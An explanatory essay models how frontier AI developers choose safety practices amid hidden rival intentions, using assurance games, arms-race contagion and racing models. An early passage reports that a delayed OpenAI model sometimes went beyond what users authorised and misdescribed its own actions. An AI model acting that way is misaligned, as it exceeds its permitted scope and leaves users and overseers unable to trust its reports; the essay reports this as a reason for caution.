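# How AI developers choose safety practices when they cannot see their rivals' intentions

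## What a developer decides and what it cannot see

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For each model, they have to choose how long to test it, on what conditions to release it, how heavily to guard it against theft, how freely their staff may use it before the public does, and whether to halt training when something looks wrong. A *safety practice* is any measure of this kind that a developer takes to lower risk at some sacrifice to itself. The sacrifice is mostly time, which is valuable because several companies are building much the same product at once and none of them can see much of what happens inside the others.

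Suppose a developer has a model ready, but its testers have found behaviour that worries them and ask for several more weeks of testing. A rival has a model of about the same strength and may release it next week or be waiting too. If the developer waits and the rival doesn't, the developer loses customers and perhaps its lead. If neither waits, two poorly tested models reach the public.

OpenAI faced a similar situation in September 2026. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra's greater persistence at finishing tasks came with unauthorised behaviour. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, wrote that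 the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and did not always describe its own actions accurately. On the same day, the rival developer Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. That is a mid-range model, so the two companies were not deciding about the same sort of product, but OpenAI could not count on other developers to pause their releases while it waited.

Release is only one of the decisions a developer makes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from Scripps News, lists several that Anthropic announced two months later. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It set a 14-day wait before its researchers could use a newly trained model to help develop later ones. It also began building computing systems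 to better protect its model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the six-week training delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company can be strict about one of these practices and relaxed about another, so calling a whole company "careful" is a simplification. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on the announcement, Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic had released updated versions of its top models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause.

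### Four things a rival can hide

A developer may not know a rival's actions, capabilities, goals, or beliefs about the developer itself. Published material reveals much more about some of these than others.

Releases are easy to observe, but most other safety actions are not. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became the second leading developer to reveal a training pause when it disclosed, around the start of September 2026, that it had paused some training for several weeks. Competitors learned of the pause when Anthropic chose to tell them. The later pretraining delay is even harder to check because, as Tech Trenches observed, nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining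 one set of models and moved its computers on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Some evidence counts against that suspicion. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its public share sale, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even the blog's author, who is critical of the company, concluded that Anthropic had moved something. But a rival that wanted to respond to the delay had to take its length and purpose on trust.

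Capabilities become visible mainly when a company releases a model. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how much a release can reveal. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to spend extra computation reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A developer that delays a release for safety reasons therefore also leaves its rivals unsure what it can do, and they may underestimate or overestimate its capabilities.

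Between releases, outsiders depend on a developer's invitation to learn about its unreleased models. Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff. As WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate is valuable to a competitor, but it doesn't show how good the unreleased models are.

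Companies publish a great deal about their goals, but it is hard to know how much weight to give these statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic wants a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one company induce others to match them. He rejects stopping development as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. A rival might believe all of this and still not know how Anthropic would act under commercial pressure. Intentions also change. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development in certain circumstances.

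The prospectus shows how ambiguous even a legally binding document can be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi read it as saying that Anthropic would not, on its own, deliberately slow the development of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Yet the same filing disclosed the delay in pretraining, which Anthropic had undertaken alone. A competitor's strategist who read the filing in October could have expected either restraint or speed.

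The hardest thing for a developer to see is what a rival believes about it. If a company delays a release, its competitor may conclude that it is cautious, that it is in technical trouble, or that it is using something powerful in-house. Each conclusion calls for a different response from the competitor, and the company can't choose which one the competitor reaches. Arbel and Tokson describe the equivalent problem between the United States and China as a security dilemma, in which each side takes measures it regards as defensive, the other sees a threat and escalates, and both end up less secure. Companies do try to influence such beliefs. Amodei recounts asking new recruits to tell the firms they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says that those firms almost always became more interested in the practice. This is a clever but unreliable way to send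 a signal. In a later commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worried that candidates might name a practice merely to show that they fitted in, which would give the other firms a false idea of how much it mattered.

Longer reports will not close these gaps by themselves. Anthropic's model documentation and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in an earlier essay, which Ball (2026) discussed in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Thezvi finds several companies' risk reports revealing, sometimes embarrassingly so, but doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that a determined company would find hard to game. He also notes that developers have given outside evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.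 They want to keep it from rivals, among others, so ordinary competition causes some of the secrecy that makes safety practices hard to verify.

### Uncertainty about rivals and uncertainty about the technology

Even a developer that knew its rivals' intentions could be unsure whether its own model is dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus describes both kinds of uncertainty. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit) reports the company as saying that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will identify every capability it should restrict. The company also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports that, according to the filing, new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

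A developer may be uncertain about how dangerous its model is, and it also faces *strategic uncertainty*, which means not knowing what other decision-makers will do because their goals, beliefs or information are hidden. More testing tells a developer about its model but not about a competitor's intentions, and the time it takes may make not knowing those intentions more harmful. An inspection agreement would reveal more about the competitor's intentions but nothing about the developer's own model. The two uncertainties are connected because a rival's behavior depends partly on its own estimate of the danger.

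### The running example: Careful or Fast

In a simple game that models this problem, a developer and its rival each choose between two actions without seeing the other's choice. *Careful* means keeping a safety practice that slows development, and *Fast* means dropping it. In each cell of the table, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

| | Rival: Careful | Rival: Fast |
|---|---|---|
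| **Developer: Careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer: Fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers are Careful, each gets 4 because they share the market and the risk stays low. If both are Fast, each gets 2 because they share the market at higher risk. If only one is Fast, it takes most of the business but also faces the danger it has created, so it gets 3 and the Careful one gets 0.

A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given one's beliefs about what the others will do. A developer that is certain its rival will be Careful chooses Careful, which gives it 4 instead of 3. If it is certain the rival will be Fast, it chooses Fast, which gives it 2 instead of 0. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. It is an equilibrium for both developers to choose Careful, because one that switched alone would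 drop from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose Fast, because one that switched alone would drop from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to race if the other races.

If the payoff for being Fast alone rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay the same, a developer with a Careful rival gets 5 by being Fast and 4 by being Careful. With a Fast rival, it still gets 2 by being Fast and 0 by being Careful. Fast is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers choose it and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both were Careful. This game is the *prisoner's dilemma*. A developer that was sure its rival would be Careful would still choose Fast, whereas in the assurance game it would be Careful too.

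Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive much the same fork from a model of two countries racing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks. The country that gets there first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with some probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$, which stands for catastrophic risk. Two unhurried countries can each expect $(A+B)/2$. A country that accelerates alone changes its expected payoff by

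$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c.$$

When this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is negative, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With $A=6$, $B=2$, $x=1/4$ and $c=2$, the payoffs are 4 for joint restraint, 3 for accelerating alone, 2 for joint acceleration and 1 for holding back alone. These match the table above, except that the last figure is 1 instead of 0. If $c$ falls to 0.5, accelerating alone yields 4.5, compared with 4 for joint restraint. With the prize unchanged, a lower estimate of the danger has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, as a bigger prize could also do.

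In their model, the cost $c$ falls on both countries as soon as one of them accelerates. A country whose rival accelerates avoids none of it by holding back, so it never benefits from being cautious alone, however large the danger. This result depends on their assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the risk, which they list as something later work might relax.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and rewards. This isn't true of AI developers. In game theory, a player's *type* is everything private about it that affects its choices, which here mainly means its goals. In the running example, a *conditional developer* gets 3 for being Fast alone, so it prefers to be careful provided its rival is careful too. A *committed racer* gets 5 for being Fast alone and prefers to race whatever its rival does. The two types can publish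 identical statements about safety. Even two conditional developers can end up with 2 each through mistaken pessimism, because each does better by being Fast if it expects the other to be Fast. A rival's beliefs about the developer therefore matter separately from the rival's goals.

### Two accounts of how the developer chooses

On the *rational choice* account, a firm forms beliefs, computes expected payoffs and picks the best action. It assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, including whether its rival is conditional or a committed racer. Careful is worth the risk if the firm's confidence that the rival is conditional is above some threshold. News affects the choice by changing these probabilities. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reconstructed Anthropic's position in this style. With illustrative figures of his own, he argued that if the company thought hurried development had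 about an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and only 60% in anyone else's, stopping alone would be a bad bet.

On the *bounded rationality* account, a firm has limited knowledge, time and computation, so it decides by simpler procedures. One is *satisficing*, or accepting the first option that meets a target (its *aspiration level*) without looking for the best one. Another is *problem-driven search*, in which the firm looks for a new practice only after results fall below the target, and starts close to what it already does. It may also copy a practice it sees at another company. Such a firm does not need to work out what its rivals want. It asks whether the model passed and, if not, what it can fix. Jain's remark that GPT-6.1 Astra missed the bar fits this description, but a firm that had calculated where to put the bar would have said the same thing.

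## Rational choice when a rival's goals or capabilities are hidden

The best argument for the rational-choice account is that it can explain a dangerous race among firms that are neither reckless nor confused. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who described arms races as stag hunts in 1978, thought they escalated partly because leaders did not understand the spiral they were in. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that leaders who understand the spiral perfectly can still end up racing simply because neither is sure what the other wants.

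### How sure a developer has to be

In the running example, write $p$ for the probability, in the developer's own judgement, that its rival will be Careful. Careful pays 4 against a Careful rival and nothing against a Fast one, so its expected payoff is $4p$. Fast pays 3 or 2, which comes to $3p + 2(1-p)$, or $p + 2$. Careful is at least as good as Fast when

$$4p \ge p + 2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

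Even a conditional developer chooses Fast if it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to be Careful, because its expected payoff is then 2.4 from Careful and 2.6 from Fast. By choosing Careful, it gains one point if the rival is Careful and loses two if not, so it needs to think the rival is at least twice as likely to be Careful as not.

Whether real developers have payoffs like these depends, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues, on how dangerous they think the technology is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, derives the threshold. It assumes that building superintelligent AI ends in catastrophe with probability $P$, that catastrophe is a loss of size $D$, that winning the race is worth $W$, and that nothing changes if both sides hold back. Building alone is then worse than joint restraint when $PD > (1-P)W$. If catastrophe is nine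 times as bad as winning is good, the race is an assurance game whenever $P$ is above 10%. The post concludes that an agreement not to build is feasible in that range, at least as far as game theory goes, and that the hard part is assuring each side that the other will comply.

It can be very hard for a party to be confident enough in its rival to hold back. The post assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, in which case a party should hold back only if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least $(1-P)W/PD$. This probability is 44% when the danger is 20%, and 90% when the danger is 11%, just above the threshold for an assurance game. Two firms can therefore know they are both in an assurance game and still need to be nearly certain of each other before either should hold back.

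The estimates in such a calculation also depend on who makes them. A reader of the post pointed out that an individual decision-maker might believe rapid success would let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age, which would make the prize far larger. A rival can hardly know whether an executive thinks this way.

### How fear spreads

So far we have taken the developer's $p$ as given. But the rival is making the same calculation, and its choice depends on what it expects the developer to do.

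Let $t$ stand for the payoff from being Fast alone, which was 3 in the original table. Suppose that $t$ differs between firms, that any value from 1 to 5 is equally likely, and that each firm knows only its own. Fast now pays $tp + 2(1-p)$, and a firm is Careful only if

$$p \ge \frac{2}{6-t}.$$

For a firm with $t$ above 4, the right-hand side is more than 1, so no belief about its rival could make it Careful. These firms, the committed racers, make up a quarter of the total, and the other three quarters are conditional developers.

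If each conditional developer starts by assuming that all the others will be Careful, it expects a Careful rival 75% of the time. A firm with $t = 3.6$ needs 83%, so it goes Fast, as does every firm with $t$ above 3.33. The others can work this out too, so they lower their estimates of how often a rival will be Careful.

| Careful share that firms expect | Highest $t$ at which Careful still pays | Careful share that results |
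|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 75% |
| 75% | 3.33 | 58% |
| 58% | 2.57 | 39% |
| 39% | 0.91 | 0% |

The share of careful firms falls to zero. A careful share $p$ could sustain itself only if $4p^2 - 5p + 2 = 0$, which has no real solution, so no equilibrium includes a careful firm. Even a firm with $t = 1$ races, although it would give up three points by racing against a Careful rival. In more than half of all pairings, both firms race even though neither is a committed racer.

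The committed racers could not do this much damage by themselves. If every conditional developer had $t = 3$, as in the original table, and racers made up a quarter of firms, $p$ would be 75%. That is above two thirds, so the conditional developers could all stay Careful. The slide needs firms in between, which are not racers but will switch if there is even a small chance that a rival is not Careful. When they switch, that chance rises and the next group switches too, and so on. The slide also needs enough racers to start it. If the top of the range for $t$ comes down from 5 towards 4, racers become rarer, and once they are 4% of firms or fewer, an equilibrium with many careful firms exists again. At exactly 4%, the careful share settles at 80%.

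Baliga and Sjöström proved the general result. In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Each has a private cost of arming, $c$, and the two costs are independent of each other. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses $d$, which is more than arming could cost any government. A government that arms alone makes some small gain. If its cost is smaller than that gain, it arms whatever it expects from the other. Write $F(c)$ for the probability that a government's cost is $c$ or less. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* is that

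$$F(c)\,d \ge c \quad \text{for every possible } c.$$

The condition is, in effect, that any government would arm if it expected every government with a lower cost of arming to do so. When this holds, every type of government arms in the only equilibrium, however small the gain from arming when the rival does not, and so however rare the true aggressors. The condition fails when low-cost governments are scarce, because a high-cost government then has little reason to worry about meeting one. If the gain is also small enough, there is an equilibrium in which some governments stay unarmed.

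For instance, suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, $d$ is 1.25, and the gain from arming alone is 0.05. One government in twenty is then an aggressor. The share that arms rises from 5% to 11% as the governments with the next-lowest costs react, then to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

The theorem doesn't carry over exactly to the running example. Baliga and Sjöström assume that a government's private cost counts equally whatever its rival does, whereas $t$ matters only when the rival is Careful. This is why the running example tolerates up to 4% racers while the weapons example tolerates none. When nearly all AI firms are Careful, each extra percentage point of Fast firms frightens only about two thirds of a point more into going Fast, so the fear dies out unless a larger shock sets it off. In the weapons example, each extra point frightens another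 1.2 points into arming, so the fear always grows. Which example is closer to the AI industry depends on how many developers are just short of being racers, and a rival has almost no way to find out.

Baliga and Sjöström note that this contagion cannot occur if everyone knows one player's preferences, so it requires distrust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that one AI developer has $t = 3$, while its rival's $t$ remains private. The developer can be Careful, since 75% of possible rivals are conditional and it needs only 67%. The rival can follow this reasoning and be Careful too, unless it is a racer. Both going Fast is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. A single firm that made its own goals credible would therefore make a careful outcome possible in three pairings out of four, even if it learned nothing new about its rival.

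### What talk can achieve

Developers have difficulty making their stated goals credible. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when it requires no sacrifice to send and binds nobody, and many public statements by AI developers come close to this. Every type of developer, including a committed racer, wants its rival to be Careful and so has a motive to send whatever message would make it so. Since every type would send the same message, the rival can't use it to tell which type it faces.

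Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. In their equilibrium, the toughest and the most peaceful governments both send a conciliatory message ("Dove"), and only those in the middle send an aggressive one ("Hawk"). If both say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the peaceful governments stay unarmed and the toughest arm. They also show that when the multiplier condition holds, it can't work for tough governments to admit to being tough and peaceful ones to say they are peaceful, because sorting the types this way makes an arms race certain.

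The governments in the middle say Hawk because they care most about matching their rival. Saying Hawk gets them into more arms races but leaves them in no doubt about what the rival will do. The toughest governments say Dove because they mean to arm anyway and want an unarmed opponent. The peaceful ones say Dove to avoid being drawn into a race, and accept that a few of the governments that say Dove to them will be lying. They can accept this risk because the middle types, through whom fear of the aggressors spread to everyone else, are no longer among those saying Dove. When aggressors are rare enough, this kind of talk lowers the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

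This result gives AI developers limited comfort. It requires aggressors to be very rare, and a quarter of all firms would be too many. Baliga and Sjöström prove that peaceful players are sometimes exploited in any equilibrium of this sort. They illustrate the danger with the naval agreement that Britain signed with Hitler in 1935, when British leaders thought trusting him was worth the risk. There are also equilibria in which both sides ignore all messages, and another in which messages are informative but peace prevails only about half the time. The theory doesn't explain how two companies would come to interpret "Hawk" and "Dove" in the way that works best. Talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race even against a rival it trusted.

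The warning about pledges does carry over to AI developers. In this equilibrium, a pledge of restraint could come from the most cooperative rivals or the most aggressive ones, but not from those in between. A rival that speaks bluntly about competition may therefore be easier to reach an understanding with than one that pledges restraint. To tell sincere pledges from insincere ones, a developer needs evidence that an aggressive rival would find hard to fake, such as conduct the developer can check over time.

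### When firms see the same danger slightly differently

Baliga and Sjöström treat each side's payoffs as independent, which suits private ambitions. But the danger of the technology is common to all AI developers, and each firm's tests measure it imperfectly. *Global games* model this kind of situation. Carlsson and van Damme introduced them in 1993, and Morris and Shin developed the theory and applied it to currency attacks and bank runs.

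Suppose that $t$ is the same for both firms, but that each sees it with a small error. A firm that reads $t$ as well above 4 goes Fast whatever it believes about the other. A firm whose reading is just under 4 knows that its rival's reading may well be over 4, so it goes Fast too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower readings. At each step, a firm on the dividing line thinks its rival's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it puts $p$ at no more than one half. At $p = 1/2$, Careful yields an expected payoff of 2 and Fast yields $(t+2)/2$, so Fast is better whenever $t$ is above 2. The reasoning therefore extends down to $t = 2$. In the running example $t$ is 3, and both firms go Fast.

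Game theorists call Fast the *risk-dominant* choice here because it is the better choice against a rival equally likely to choose Fast or Careful. With no error, both firms could settle on Careful. A tiny error rules this out, since a firm that knows $t$ is close to 3 still can't be sure what its rival thinks the firm believes, and so on through further levels of belief about belief. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Morris and Shin also showed that a single outcome can result either from close agreement between the players' private readings or from wide independent differences between their payoffs.

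Later work on global games suggests a remedy, because precise enough public information can bring back the second equilibrium, which makes Careful possible again but does not guarantee it. Test results may thus be more useful when two developers read them together than when each obtains them separately, because reading them together lets each developer know what the other has seen.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found a similar split in a model of when to release. Two firms can each release an AI system now or test it further and release later. A system may be unsafe, the two systems' risks are correlated, and a firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Both firms releasing too early can be the only equilibrium or one of several. Choi and colleagues call the second case "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. A stronger first-mover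 advantage makes early release more likely. So does a closer correlation between the two systems' risks, because a firm gains most from releasing before its rival when both systems turn out to be safe.

They also found the opposite problem. If a firm's own tests are poor and its rival's system is similar, it may prefer to let the rival release first and see whether anything goes wrong. A competitor could easily mistake this delay for caution, when the firm is using another firm's release as a test.

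### When capabilities are hidden

A developer might know what its rival wants but not how good the rival's models are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the usual starting point for this problem. In its model, $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability $x$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum $\mu$, and each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $x - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

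A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. With $e = 0$, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with $e = 1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by cutting safety.

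Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose the same safety. Cutting it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

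$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, its safety is $x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the largest risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.4 chooses safety 0.2, and one with 1.4 chooses 0.7. The stronger team always wins, so disaster is likely mainly when every team is weak.

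If everyone knows everything, the leader's choice depends on its advantage over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team would have to choose safety below $s - \Delta$, so its expected payoff from winning would be at most $s - \Delta$. Losing gives it $(1-e)s$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. The second team does not try to overtake when $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. If the leader were more cautious, the second team would have an incentive to overtake it by choosing less safety than the leader.

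These formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams when $\mu$ is 1.5.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only spoil a victory it already had. Knowledge removes this doubt from the weak team and from the team that is only just behind, where the doubt had encouraged caution. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, learning the rival's capability raises the risk slightly when enmity is 1 but lowers it when enmity is 0.5. This does not quite support the claim in their abstract that danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own.

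Total ignorance is also not an option for AI developers today, because they constantly test their own models. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. For developers now, the practical comparison is between the last two rows.

In those two rows, enmity makes a much larger difference than learning the rival's capability, and developers could in principle reduce their enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away a share of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because some of the winner's gains go to causes that the loser also values. If firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they regard as only 20% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.56,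 and a leader with an advantage of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. The firms must believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much new power might be able to avoid paying.

### Why disclosure can help or harm

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score wins for certain, however narrow its lead. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this assumption for a race between two states, and the change turns out to matter a good deal. Each state's performance $k$ is still its capability minus its safety, but the probability that state $i$ beats state $j$ is now

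$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i) + \exp(mk_j)}.$$

The number $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 73% when $m$ is 10, and over 99% when $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. If each state knows only its own capability, or if neither state knows any capabilities, the risk always rises with $m$ unless the risk is zero. The race is again at least as safe when neither state knows any capabilities as when each knows only its own.

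When states reveal their capabilities to each other, the effect on safety depends on how close they are. If one is far ahead, both compete less, because the leader has little to fear and the other has little hope of winning. Closely matched states cut safety sharply, since a little more speed could decide the race. Which effect is larger depends on the race's decisiveness, $m$. In one set of simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when $m$ was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a less decisive race, states that know they are closely matched gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength adjust much more slowly.

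Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical examples. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the Americans sped up their own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Their account of the 1950s missile race is less convincing. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, the US Air Force believed itself far behind, and the United States built quickly, reaching 40 missiles by 1961, when the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues class this as a case of private information. But by their reasoning about public information, a state that believed itself far behind should have competed less. Hand-picked episodes like these show what the mechanisms might look like in practice but can't establish how often they operate.

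The gap between AI developers is probably small, if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Publishing their capabilities would then confirm to each company that it was in a close race. Whether this leads them to cut safety depends on whether a lead of a few weeks brings a lasting advantage, and companies may disagree about that. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that everyone knows how decisive the race is. They point out that without this assumption, a state that thinks a small lead matters little might still cut corners because it believes its rival thinks otherwise. Disclosing goals and disclosing capabilities are therefore separate decisions. A developer that convinces a rival it is a conditional developer can stop fear from spreading, but if it also shows the rival its latest model, both may start to race faster.

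Two of their extensions fit the AI industry better than the basic model. In the first, the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster, as it would where several companies release powerful models. Every competitor then takes less care, because some of the benefit of its caution goes to the others. In the second, one competitor minds a disaster less than another, and the more cautious one lowers its own safety in response.

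More competitors generally raise the risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five at an enmity of 1 raises the risk under total ignorance from 25% to 70%. With private information and a large $\mu$, however, extra teams can reduce the risk because a weak team is then less likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing to build human-level AI even though each expects to be worse off once it arrives. Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings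 the technology sooner, but it lowers the risk only when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it when there are more.

### Do firms need precise beliefs?

An obvious objection to this is that no executive knows the probability that a rival will be careful. Any figure would be a guess, and a company that claimed to have calculated it to two decimal places would be overestimating its own accuracy.

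A defender of rational choice can answer that the exact probability hardly matters. A conditional developer with the payoffs of the running example needs to know only whether $p$ is above or below two thirds. Beliefs of 70% and 95% lead to the same action, as do beliefs of 10% and 60%. The firm is most likely to choose wrongly when $p$ is near the threshold, but it loses little by doing so. For example, a firm that is Careful when the true probability is 60% loses 0.2 of a point in expectation. People often make decisions of this kind without estimating probabilities.

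This answer is good but assumes that the developer knows the threshold. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its technology is will also be unsure of $t$, its payoff from being Fast alone. At $t = 2$, it needs only a 50% probability that its rival will be Careful to justify being Careful itself, but at $t = 3.5$ it needs 80%. If it estimated that probability at 55% to 75%, it could not tell whether its estimate met the threshold. A mistake can also hurt the rival more than the developer that makes it. When a developer wrongly goes Fast against a Careful rival, it loses one point and the rival loses four.

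The answer fails altogether when the fear-spreading argument applies, because $p$ then depends on everyone else's reasoning, and a slight difference in the starting point can change it completely. In the running example, there is an equilibrium in which 80% of firms are Careful if 4% of firms are committed racers, but none in which any firm is Careful if 5% are, and no developer could tell which of these two industries it was in.

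People also wouldn't follow the argument to its end. With 5% racers, the careful share reaches zero only after more than twenty-five rounds of reasoning about what each firm expects the others to expect. After five rounds it is still about 86%, and an executive who stopped thinking there would stay Careful if her own $t$ were 3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that firms could instead reach an equilibrium by gradually lowering their safety as the others do the same. This doesn't need a long chain of reasoning, but each firm must notice when another cuts its testing by a week, and firms usually can't see that.

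## Satisficing: safety as a target to be met

It is normal for an executive to give up after a few rounds of guessing what her rival expects. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations that theories of rational choice require. In those theories, the chooser has to know every possible outcome in advance, value each one, rank them all consistently and usually assign each a probability. Simon wanted a theory for people and organisations that can't do this.

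### Looking for an option that is good enough

Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary. Suppose that option $a$ could lead to any outcome in the set $S_a$, and that $S'$ is a set of outcomes the chooser finds satisfactory. The chooser looks for an $a$ such that

$$S_a \subseteq S',$$

which means that everything the option could lead to is good enough. The chooser examines options one at a time, stops at the first that passes, and needs no probabilities.

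Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can unfold in about $10^{24}$ ways. In two positions he tried, a player looking only for a move that led to a clearly winning position had to consider fewer than 100 lines of play.

Someone selling a house would prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, even if both are satisfactory. But as Simon pointed out, she often has to accept or refuse one offer before seeing the next. He showed that her best minimum price for any day is the price she could expect to get if the house did not sell that day. To calculate it, she would need to know the chances of every offer on every later day. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high minimum and adjusts it as offers come in.

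A developer that sets a pass mark for its models likewise doesn't have to calculate whether three more weeks of testing would be worthwhile.

### Rivals whose goals nobody can list

Deciding by targets is especially attractive when the unknowns are other firms' goals. A developer may wonder whether a rival wants to reach the market first, impress investors, attract researchers, or stop if it sees real danger. Ten such yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 types of rival, and four rivals allow about a trillion combinations. Estimating only the probability $p$ that a rival will be Careful avoids listing these types, but a developer that hasn't thought of its rival's real motive can't know how much probability to set aside for what it missed.

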